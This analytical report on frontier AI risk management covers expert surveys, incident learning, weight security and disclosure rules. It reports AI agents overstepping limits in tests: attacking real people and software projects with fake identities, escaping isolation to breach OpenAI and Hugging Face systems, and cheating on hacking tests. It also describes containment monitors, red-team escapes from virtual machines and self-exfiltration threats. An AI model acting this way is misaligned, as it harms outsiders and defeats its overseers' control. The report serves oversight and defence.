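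The samples are a further weakness. Only a quarter of the people Uuk and colleagues invited took part, and people from industry made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of respondents. Schuett and colleagues had a better response rate, but they say their list of experts probably favoured people they already knew. They recommend that future surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

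The second survey also isn't an independent check on the first. Uuk and colleagues cite Schuett's work as a source for more than half of their 27 measures. They also chose measures partly based on whether experts had already recommended them for similar risks, so it is unsurprising that the experts they surveyed approved of the list.

Low scores may be more informative than high ones. The low-scoring practices of notifying competitors, notifying governments and avoiding capability jumps all depend on how other people respond, so experts may have worried about helping rivals or losing ground to them, though this is a guess because Schuett and colleagues didn't ask for reasons. Staff at AI companies rated practices higher than academics did overall (1.54 against 1.16), but rated notifying a government before deployment lower (0.5 against 1.5). They also rated pausing when dangerous capabilities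 appear lower than other respondents did (1.4 against 1.9). The last two gaps are not statistically significant in such a small sample, but a developer should be wary of relying on its own staff to judge practices that would restrict it.

Expert opinion can also go out of date. Treating internal deployment as carefully as external deployment scored only 1.0 in 2023, before agents could do much damage inside a company, but some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing, long before any public release. Uuk and colleagues ran their survey when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were among the leading models.

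These surveys still help rule out some doubts. No respondent disagreed with seven of Schuett's 50 practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities, so few people in this field are likely to think them harmful. A survey designed to test robustness would also describe each practice precisely, state its cost, and ask experts to estimate its benefit and its chance of doing harm in each of several scenarios.

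### Agreement between people with opposite forecasts

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who disagree about most other things. In April 2025, two widely read works gave very different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, tells a detailed story in which AI automates AI research and becomes far more capable than people within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will take decades. These accounts closely match the fast and gradual scenarios.

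In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They supported transparency, auditing and reporting, and wanted governments to become better at tracking the AI industry. They also agreed that it would be bad for a company to go through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in secret. But they thought the spread of AI through the economy for ordinary uses was generally good.

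This comes close to testing whether a practice does more good than harm in two scenarios, with each scenario represented by people who expect it. A practice can also be useful in the two scenarios for different reasons, which helps because an error in one argument would not affect the other. If AI progress is fast, reports about internal models might be the only way for outsiders to learn that a company has automated its research. If progress is gradual, reports allow regulators and other companies to learn from small failures.

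However, the essay was written to find common ground, so it isn't a fair sample of what each side wants. Its wording is also abstract, like that of the surveys, and people who support "auditing" may have very different audits in mind. Neither side specialises in the state-directed or diffused scenarios. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt to dangerous AI development, might support everything in the essay but consider it far too little. People who want AI to advance as fast as possible might oppose compulsory audits. A practice would pass a harder test if both of these groups supported it too.

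### Robust Decision Making

Planners often start by predicting the future and then look for the plan that suits it best. Robust Decision Making, the computer-aided method from RAND, works in the opposite direction. Analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails. There are five steps:

1. Analysts and decision-makers agree on the options, the uncertain factors they can't control, the outcomes that matter and how all of these are related. The analysts turn the relationships into a computer model.
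2. They run each option through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors. They don't need to agree on how likely each future is.
3. An algorithm searches for a few simple conditions that most of the failures have in common.
4. The decision-makers compare the options under those conditions and consider whether the conditions are likely enough to worry about.
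5. They design new options to fix the weaknesses they have found, then repeat the process.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer simulates a plan for protecting its model weights in 1,000 futures, and that thieves succeed in 200 of them. The algorithm finds 180 futures in which the attackers had a government's resources and more than 50 employees could reach the weights. Thieves succeeded in 150 of these. Analysts judge such a result by two measures:

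coverage = failures that meet the conditions ÷ all failures = 150/200 = 75%

density = failures that meet the conditions ÷ all futures that meet them = 150/180 ≈ 83%

High coverage means that the conditions account for most of the failures, and high density means that most cases meeting the conditions are failures. The developer can't control who attacks it, but it can reduce the number of employees with access and run the simulation again to see whether that helps. It can do this without settling how likely a government is to attack.

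The method has a good record in water planning. In a 2010 paper, Robert Lempert and David Groves of RAND described their work with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a southern California water supplier planning for an uncertain climate. They found that the agency's existing plan could lead to high costs under three conditions: a large drop in rainfall, a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water, and less rain soaking into the region's groundwater.

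Lempert and Groves then tested versions of the plan that the agency could adjust as it learned more, and found that these led to high costs in fewer futures. In one version, the agency expanded groundwater storage and water recycling early, monitored supply and demand, and invested in efficiency and storm water capture if it foresaw shortages. This result further supports treating reversibility as a criterion for AI developers.

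The findings come from a simulation, so they are only as reliable as its model. Hydrologists can base such a model on long rainfall records and well-tested groundwater equations. There is no comparable model of how an AI company's practices affect the chance of catastrophe, because researchers don't yet agree on how an AI system with the wrong goals would behave or how rival companies would react to a pause.

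The use of more conventional methods is also at an early stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that frontier AI risk management has made comparatively little use of the large literature on managing risk, engineering safe systems and analysing hazards. The paper attributes some of the open problems to a lack of scientific consensus, others to conflicts between new AI safety practices and established frameworks, and the rest to poor implementation. Robust Decision Making is more demanding than many established methods because it needs a model that can simulate thousands of futures. Its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

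A developer could still use parts of it. Some questions are narrow enough to model, such as the routes an intruder could take to reach the weights. For broader questions, staff could list the futures in which a practice would fail and look for what they have in common, even without a computer. This is useful mainly because it makes supporters of a practice search for its weaknesses. The percentages from a full simulation could seem more precise than they are.

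### Borrowing from other hazardous industries

Another approach is to start with practices that have worked in other fields. Ziosi and colleagues describe two recent efforts to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. One offers systematic ways to identify and analyse risks, and the other is a complete framework for managing them. Several of the measures in Uuk's survey have similar origins. For example, multi-party authorisation, which requires more than one person to approve a critical decision, comes from organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents. Many of the experts who favoured incident reporting pointed to its success in aviation. Some wanted reports to cover near misses as well as actual harm, although one warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people reading them.

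A practice's long record in another industry is better evidence than a survey, because the practice has already survived budget cuts, careless staff and commercial pressure. That record is most persuasive when the practice addresses human weaknesses found in all organisations, such as a reluctance to admit mistakes.

The comparison is weaker where it depends on the technology. Established safety standards begin with a product's intended use and foreseeable misuse. A medical device has a limited range of uses, whereas a frontier model can do a huge variety of tasks, and its abilities change with the instructions and tools it receives. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

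Airlines can also learn from millions of flights, but AI developers have no past catastrophes to help them estimate how often one will occur. Several AI agents have also recently done something like looking for ways around their safety equipment, which aircraft don't do.

### Learning from AI incidents

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, had such an incident in 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered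 how it designs tests and their environments.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar incident, in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal hacking tests. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

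Incidents like these are strong evidence that a type of failure is possible, and they can show which control failed. They also give researchers a real case of misbehaviour to explain. In October 2026 AISI examined why the model in its incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on), and drew broader lessons about model behaviour and oversight.

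Government agencies have begun to turn this experience into general advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a guide from three American agencies responsible for technical standards, electronic intelligence and cybersecurity. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. (It refers to AI as "super intelligence", the current US administration's general term for the technology.)

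The guide's practices cover an incident from start to finish. An organisation should prepare technical controls and staff, monitor agents for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work. If something goes wrong, it should preserve evidence, shut the activity down and verify that it can contain the agents before letting them resume. It should also tell the people affected, the government and the public. Most of this is ordinary cybersecurity, and the guide links its advice to existing standards. The main difference is that the intruder may be the organisation's own AI, with advanced hacking skills and access to the systems it is attacking.

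The guide is mainly about misaligned AI and much less about theft, misuse or an attempt by a company's leaders to seize power. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. This excludes cases in which the operator or an outside attacker directed the agent, though the practices could help in those cases too.

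All learning from incidents has a similar limitation, because it works better for dangers that give warning. A model might show many small signs of misalignment before it causes serious harm, but a foreign government might steal its weights without any warning that the company notices. Researchers also can't tell from incidents how common a failure is unless they know how many tests went well and how many failures went unreported.

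People can draw different lessons from the same incident. OpenAI uses its own incident to argue for stronger security and monitoring, and also for giving people who defend computer systems access to advanced AI. The incident is direct evidence for better containment, but weaker evidence for wider access to advanced AI, which OpenAI sells.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites recent cases in which agents broke out of test environments, gained access to government systems and bypassed safeguards. It lists ten gaps, including independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal deployment, mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Third-party audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection were also among the eight leading measures in Uuk's expert survey. This overlap is modestly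 encouraging because the committee was responding to events that happened after the survey. But the committee also relied on witnesses and written evidence, so its conclusions aren't independent of expert opinion.

### How the AI Security Institute chose its priorities

In September 2026 the British government promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. The following month, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices the institute considered most urgent. AISI argues that rapid progress has outpaced several methods for managing risk and overseeing frontier models, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models. The institute therefore focused on new technical practices and controls that would help close the gap between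 capabilities and safeguards.

AISI based its choices on three years of testing and research, and on its work with AI companies and other technical bodies, including its American counterpart. It tests models from several companies, so it can see which problems recur, information that most survey respondents lack. For example, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability. In September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A company that saw only its own results might take either finding for an isolated fault.

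The institute's priorities are an imperfect guide to which practices are robustly good. A practice can be urgent because it addresses a new problem, yet do little in other scenarios. Important practices may get less attention because many companies already follow them. AISI's experience is also mostly technical, so it can offer more guidance on containing an agent than on preventing a company's leaders from misusing one.

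AISI wants to develop best practice with companies and others, and doesn't intend to impose requirements. These practices could later become the basis for formal standards. Companies that help develop them are more likely to find them workable and adopt them. But an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation may find it harder to recommend something that every developer dislikes.

### Testing the practices themselves

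Researchers can measure the effect of some practices directly by applying a safeguard, trying to defeat it and recording what happens. AISI now does this regularly. In October 2026 it tested whether removing dangerous biological data before training makes openly released protein models safer. The filtering was effective and selective, but AISI found that its effect might not survive fine-tuning, in which users train a model further on their own data. That matters most in the diffused scenario, where many people could fine-tune models without supervision.

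AISI has also attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor their models internally. Withstanding skilled attackers is better evidence that a monitor works than expert approval alone, and a failed test shows the company what to repair. But a good result applies only to the models and attack methods tested. A developer needs to repeat the test as models improve, because a monitor that catches today's agents may miss more capable ones.

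Direct tests are far less useful for practices that work by changing what people do. Researchers can attack a monitor hundreds of times in a week, but they can't rerun the AI industry to see whether publishing safety information makes companies more careful or whether one company's pause slows the others. Developers therefore have to rely on arguments about how people will react, experience from other industries, and the judgement of people with different expectations about the future.

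## Securing model weights and development systems

Security is one of the few practices a developer can test by direct attack, and it reduces risk even if no one else changes their behavior. But strong security is expensive and slows research, and it protects both the public and whoever controls the model.

### What thieves could take

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best-known study of the problem, drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It focused on weights because they combine everything that makes a frontier model hard to build. Someone who steals training data or code must still pay for a training run, but someone who steals the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which they might be able to infer from the weights. RAND cited a reported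 cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief could also use the model without restrictions or monitoring. By 2024, the weights of at least one model, among the most capable of its time, had already leaked irreversibly.

Model weights are easier to guard than many other secrets, such as a model's architecture, which an engineer could memorize. Weights fill terabytes of storage, so copying them takes time and is easier to notice, and most employees can use a model without direct access to its weights.

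Algorithms and training methods are harder to protect for the same reason. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how this knowledge spreads across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. A short conversation can reveal some of it. In an extreme case, such a leak could matter more than a stolen model. If a researcher found a way to train frontier models at a thousandth of the usual cost, anyone who learned it could keep training new ones.

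### Attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, then defined five security levels according to which class a company could withstand.

| Security level | Attackers the company should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals, terrorists and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
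| 4 | Routine operations by the states that are best at hacking |
| 5 | The same states' top-priority operations |

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, and RAND assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level that needs it. Eight of these methods are probably beyond the first three classes of attacker but within reach of states, so a company can't get to level 4 or 5 just by doing more of what got it to level 3.

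The scores are for a single operation, so a company facing many attempts is in more danger than they indicate. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed is 64%.

Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods, which makes RAND's list stronger evidence than a survey of opinion. The scores for states are less certain, because experts agreed much more about the abilities of criminals. Most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on known attacks are therefore probably too low.

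### The main measures and what they cost

A company that blocks one route of attack is still exposed to others, so it needs several measures at once. A first step is to keep fewer copies of the weights, on fewer machines, and to give fewer people access to them. Staff can work through an interface that returns the model's answers but not its weights. *What AI companies should do* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) also recommends multi-party access, under which more than one person must approve a sensitive action. These controls make people wait for permission and make faults harder to trace. They probably slow researchers who study a model's internal workings more than most other staff, and many of those researchers work on safety.

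Stein-Perlman also suggests upload limits, which cap how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the machines normally send out 10 gigabytes of text a day. With a cap of 20 gigabytes a day, a thief who used all the spare capacity would need 200 days to copy everything. The cap does little to hinder people who work inside the protected system, although it slows moving large files out. It can't stop someone from stealing the hardware or from sending out an algorithm that fits in a short message.

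Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. Ordinary encryption protects stored files, but a computer normally has to decrypt them before use. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of the chip, which first checks that it is running approved software. Even the machine's administrator can't read the contents. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND wanted this protection to become standard. Confidential computing takes extra engineering, limits the choice of hardware and makes programs harder to debug.

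Insider-threat programmes deal with employees who steal and those whom outsiders have bribed, blackmailed or planted. They typically vet staff, look for unusual access to sensitive files and give employees a safe way to report approaches from outsiders. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many dangers but generally agreed that insiders were a serious one. Vetting slows hiring and may exclude good candidates, and close monitoring can damage trust.

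Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protecting algorithms through compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete idea. They also define five levels of security. The first two mostly extend ordinary business security, and the third adds formal classification of secrets and separate networks. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years and require government help.

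Keeping research ideas secret probably slows research more than any other kind of security, because researchers make progress partly by combining each other's ideas. Stein-Perlman would focus on securing weights and code instead, partly because staff who can't talk to outsiders may think less clearly. That seems like the right first priority, except for the rare discovery that would make dangerous models very cheap to train.

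### How well AI models can break into networks

AI has made attackers stronger. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by AISI. AISI then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's latest models on the hardest one, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

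AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy with a security firm, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt. The newer ones succeeded in every run they completed:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
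| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in these simulations.

The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly points out that the result doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. The security firm Irregular also found limits in a separate assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

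Even so, these results weaken RAND's classification, which assumes that advanced attacks require the money and staff of a state. A criminal gang that could run such a model without safeguards, for a few hundred dollars per run, might be as dangerous as some attackers in a higher class. Defences that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer meet it. A thief who stole the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could also use the model to help steal others.

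Defenders can use the same abilities. AISI's engineers have used frontier models to look for errors in the institute's research platform. An attacker needs to find only one unprotected route, but defenders can test their own systems as often as they like and fix what they find. It isn't clear yet which side will gain more.

### When the model is the intruder

An AI model can also attack from inside the organisation that is developing or testing it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an example from July 2026, in which the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

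In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from their test environment. The misconduct began on 25 July. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the agents as they worked, but AISI's general security monitoring flagged suspicious traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

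AISI thinks the agents were mainly trying to complete the task. Errors in the instructions led some of them to believe they couldn't solve it within the rules, but others broke the rules even with correct instructions. Nobody had specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

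AISI tightened its rules afterwards. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which was previously the default for this kind of test. New monitoring can block actions as they happen, and staff check that an agent can solve each task in the intended way. These changes are meant to maintain safety even if a capable model tries to exceed its instructions.

The institute then tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations, where it could take no real-world actions. The model attempted supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of them (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) notes that the model's filters against hacking were off, so the figure measures what it attempts without them. The result still suggests that the July behaviour wasn't unique to one developer's model.

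OpenAI's incident that month was worse in one respect, because the models escaped an environment meant to isolate them. They were looking for the answers to the hacking test they were taking and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

These cases matter for weight security because a model in development is already inside the company's outer defences. Companies also let models write code for the systems that train and run them. Stein-Perlman warns that a misaligned model could use such access to take control of a data centre or copy itself elsewhere. Isolation and upload limits help against both human thieves and the model.

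### What containment costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some figures for how much containing models delayed the company's work. After the incident, OpenAI stopped many research tasks that let models run code or use the internet, then checked each before allowing it to resume. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August.

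OpenAI isolated risky tasks more strongly and arranged its networks so that no single failure would give a model access to the internet. It also expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word), and pass anything suspicious to more sophisticated automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

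An hour is much better than the three days that AISI's agents had, and well short of the five hours that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its fastest break-in, though faster models will reduce that margin. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. If it covered all of a company's work and the company couldn't buy more chips, the company would get about 17% less done.

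In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving training and testing into offline environments. The company then had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The company resumed frontier training with stronger defences. This is a good example of a developer testing a practice by attacking it, but the findings also suggest that isolation will need constant repair.

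A model can learn a lot about its testers without leaving its test environment. In an AISI experiment in April 2026, an agent worked out which organisation was testing it, who one of the people running it was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place. Information like this could help a model recognise a test or deceive the people running it.

### Where leading developers stand

In its August account, OpenAI doesn't say which of RAND's levels it meets, and it writes much more about containing models than about keeping out spies. For algorithms, RAND says the lower levels match practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", which is a cautious guess rather than a finding.

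The July incident is firmer evidence about one company, OpenAI. Models under test moved through its research systems until they reached the internet, so a skilled human team with a foothold there might have done the same. The weights may have had stronger protection than the test systems. But a top-priority state operation would have far more time and staff, and could use methods such as bribery. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have reached level 5 by mid-2026, and it is doubtful that it had reached level 4. Other developers' security could be better or worse.

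Level 5 may not yet be achievable for a model that serves customers online. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported that RAND believed current methods probably couldn't secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

Partial security is still useful, because defences that would fail against a state can stop a criminal gang. But a company that secures one copy of its weights and leaves another less protected may gain very little. Commercial pressure makes such gaps likely. RAND concluded from the experience of nuclear, chemical and health-care companies that security standards need capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement to work.

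### Security in the four scenarios

Weight security is most valuable in the fast scenario. If a company has automated AI research, a thief who steals its model could automate research too. Stein-Perlman argues that such a theft would prevent the company from slowing down while staying ahead, and would rule out any agreement that depends on few parties having the technology. Containment is just as important, because the most capable models would be working on the company's own systems, out of public view.

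In the gradual scenario, a stolen model loses its value as competitors catch up. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Preventing a theft might therefore delay wide access to similar hacking abilities by only a few months, though defenders could use that time to fix the flaws that a new model finds. AISI cautions that this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in hacking ability, so the delay could be longer.

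A government that controlled AI development would probably demand strong security, and a company that already had suitable buildings and vetted staff could provide it sooner. Rival states would also have the strongest motive to steal the weights. However, RAND warns that weights are much harder for companies to protect from intelligence services willing to operate in their own country, so security does little to prevent a forced government takeover.

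The clearest way security could do harm is also in the state-directed scenario. In Barnett and Scher's *Threat of Sabotage*, rivals might attack a project that was about to become impenetrable. But keeping security weak is a poor way to prevent such an attack, because it also lets rivals steal the model and may let terrorists in.

Weight security helps least in the diffused scenario, since guarding a model is nearly pointless if anyone can download an equivalent. The same is true when a developer publishes its own weights. Containment remains useful, because an agent that attacks outsiders during a test does the same damage no matter how many similar models exist. Theft is one way the diffused scenario could arise, so weight security also helps by making that scenario less likely.

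A developer gains from security even if its rivals have none. A thief can steal a rival's model instead, but would miss out on at most the secure developer's lead over that rival. The benefit of acting alone is therefore large for a company far ahead of the others and small for one in the middle of the field.

### Whether the highest level is premature

Stein-Perlman thinks that security against top-priority state operations is too costly to adopt before a company needs it. A developer should instead prepare to switch to it quickly, for instance within three months. As an example of reasonable upper limits, Stein-Perlman suggests $10 billion to set up, $10 billion a year to run and a 75% slowdown in research. The developer should begin with physical work, such as building or refitting data centres, since AI will be able to help with much of the rest later.

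A 75% slowdown would be very hard to sustain. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that continues at full speed. The developer would make three months of progress in a year and lose its lead after eight months. If a lower level of security slowed its research by 10%, it would lose only 1.2 months of its lead each year. A theft could erase the whole lead, so this security would be worthwhile if it reduced the annual chance of theft by more than 1.2/6, or 20 percentage points. The required reduction would be smaller if the calculation also included the harm that thieves could do with the model.

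This supports adopting the cheaper levels now and urgently preparing for the top one. Stein-Perlman wrote in 2024 that AI able to greatly accelerate research could plausibly appear as early as 2027, and that companies should be ready before then. On that timetable, they should be ready about now. Someone who expects such AI decades later could reasonably spend less, but data centres take years to build, and a company that waits for clear evidence may not have enough time. Stein-Perlman also warns that even RAND's level 5 will probably be too weak once such AI exists, because the weights will be among the most valuable assets in the world.

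A promise not to build a dangerous model until its weights are secure would not solve this problem by itself. If the buildings weren't ready in time, the company would have to break the promise or stop while less careful developers continued.

### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Security measures that stop outsiders from stealing a model can also hide danger, because they may keep outsiders from learning what the model can do. Compartmentalisation makes this worse, since fewer employees can see the whole project and object to it. If the company's leaders planned to use a powerful model to seize control, tight security would help them keep the model to themselves.

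A developer can avoid much of this conflict by separating what would help a thief from what the public needs to know. It can guard its weights and training methods while still disclosing what a model can do, how it behaved in tests and what went wrong. Auditors need more access than the public, which creates security risks that RUSI, a British defence think tank, is studying. But a company can give auditors supervised access on its own premises.

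Some security measures also limit the people in charge. If copying the weights or changing a model's instructions requires other people's approval, a chief executive can't do either secretly. This works only if those people are free to refuse and the chief executive can't change the rules. Most security plans focus on outsiders and junior staff, so a developer worried about a seizure of power would have to add these protections. Otherwise, better security could increase that risk, especially in the fast scenario.

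### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a model's weights are perfectly protected, customers can use its answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. RAND's 2024 list of 38 attack methods included distillation and attempts to reconstruct a model from its responses. The experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

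Distillation reduces the value of weight security but doesn't remove it. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and the copier must already have a reasonably good model and the computing power to train it further. Someone who steals the weights gets the full model immediately. A developer can make distillation harder by verifying customers' identities, limiting how much each can use and looking for suspicious patterns of requests. However, determined copiers can spread their requests over many accounts, and these checks inconvenience honest customers.

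Outsiders can't distil a model that a company uses only internally, so weight security keeps most of its value in the fast scenario. In the gradual scenario, developers sell their best models soon after training them, and rivals could gain much of what theft would give them by distilling those models. Weight security therefore probably wouldn't preserve a company's long lead in that scenario.

### Whether a secure lead speeds up the race

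A developer that is safely ahead can slow down and study its models. It could also use its lead to go faster, and rivals who can no longer steal its work may invest more in their own. The effect of better security on racing is therefore hard to predict.

Weak security similarly gives the leading company little reason to hold back. If it expects a rival to steal its next model, any time it spends on safety lets the rival catch up. A rival that can steal models also saves the cost of developing them, which leaves it more money to compete. Strong security allows the leader to pause without giving up its position, but doesn't force it to.

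OpenAI's two-week pause and its delayed training run show that a leading company will sometimes accept delays. But the company was responding to an embarrassing incident and to signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model, so its decision is weak evidence of how it would use a secure lead in calmer circumstances.

Security seems more likely to reduce overall risk than to increase it, because it directly prevents theft, while any harm depends on how rivals react. The main exception is a race between states in which the trailing state fears losing permanently. In that case, securing the model would be safer if the rival could reliably learn the project's purpose and progress without being able to take the model.

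## Publishing safety information and reporting incidents

Telling outsiders what a model can do and what has gone wrong costs much less than top-level security, but it reduces risk only if someone acts on the information. The benefit therefore depends on who receives the information and how soon.

### How disclosure reduces risk

When a company publishes safety information, other people can find errors it missed, or discover that they have made the same ones. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. Irregular, which was running Meta's test, said the cause was a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic's disclosure may or may not have led Meta to look, but all of a supplier's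 customers can learn of a fault at the supplier from one customer's report.

Disclosure can also give governments time to respond. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to disclose the intrusion. The portal held only aggregate data, but after a break-in at a hospital or power company, a similar delay could let the damage spread.

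Finally, published promises make it easier to see when a company breaks them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Publishing the pledges didn't prevent this, but it let critics object to specific changes.

Companies can't be relied on to disclose embarrassing facts voluntarily. Google didn't reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during tests in May until The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Irregular ran those tests too, so an earlier report might have led other developers to check their own tests.

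### "Trust but verify"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made some disclosure compulsory. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, trace its "trust but verify" approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The state trusts companies because they hold much of the expertise, but public bodies check their claims. Legislators who don't yet know what to require can use the evidence to write better rules later.

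The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, is more detailed and gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and has to show that it complies with the Act by other means. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

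| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Public summary of risk assessments at release | Full report to the EU's AI Office, normally by release; public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | No separate regular report |
| Incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

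California's law leaves much to the people implementing it. Singer and colleagues ask which companies it should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by importance. The answers will matter elsewhere, because New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. (One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another author now works for the Californian office that receives the reports.)

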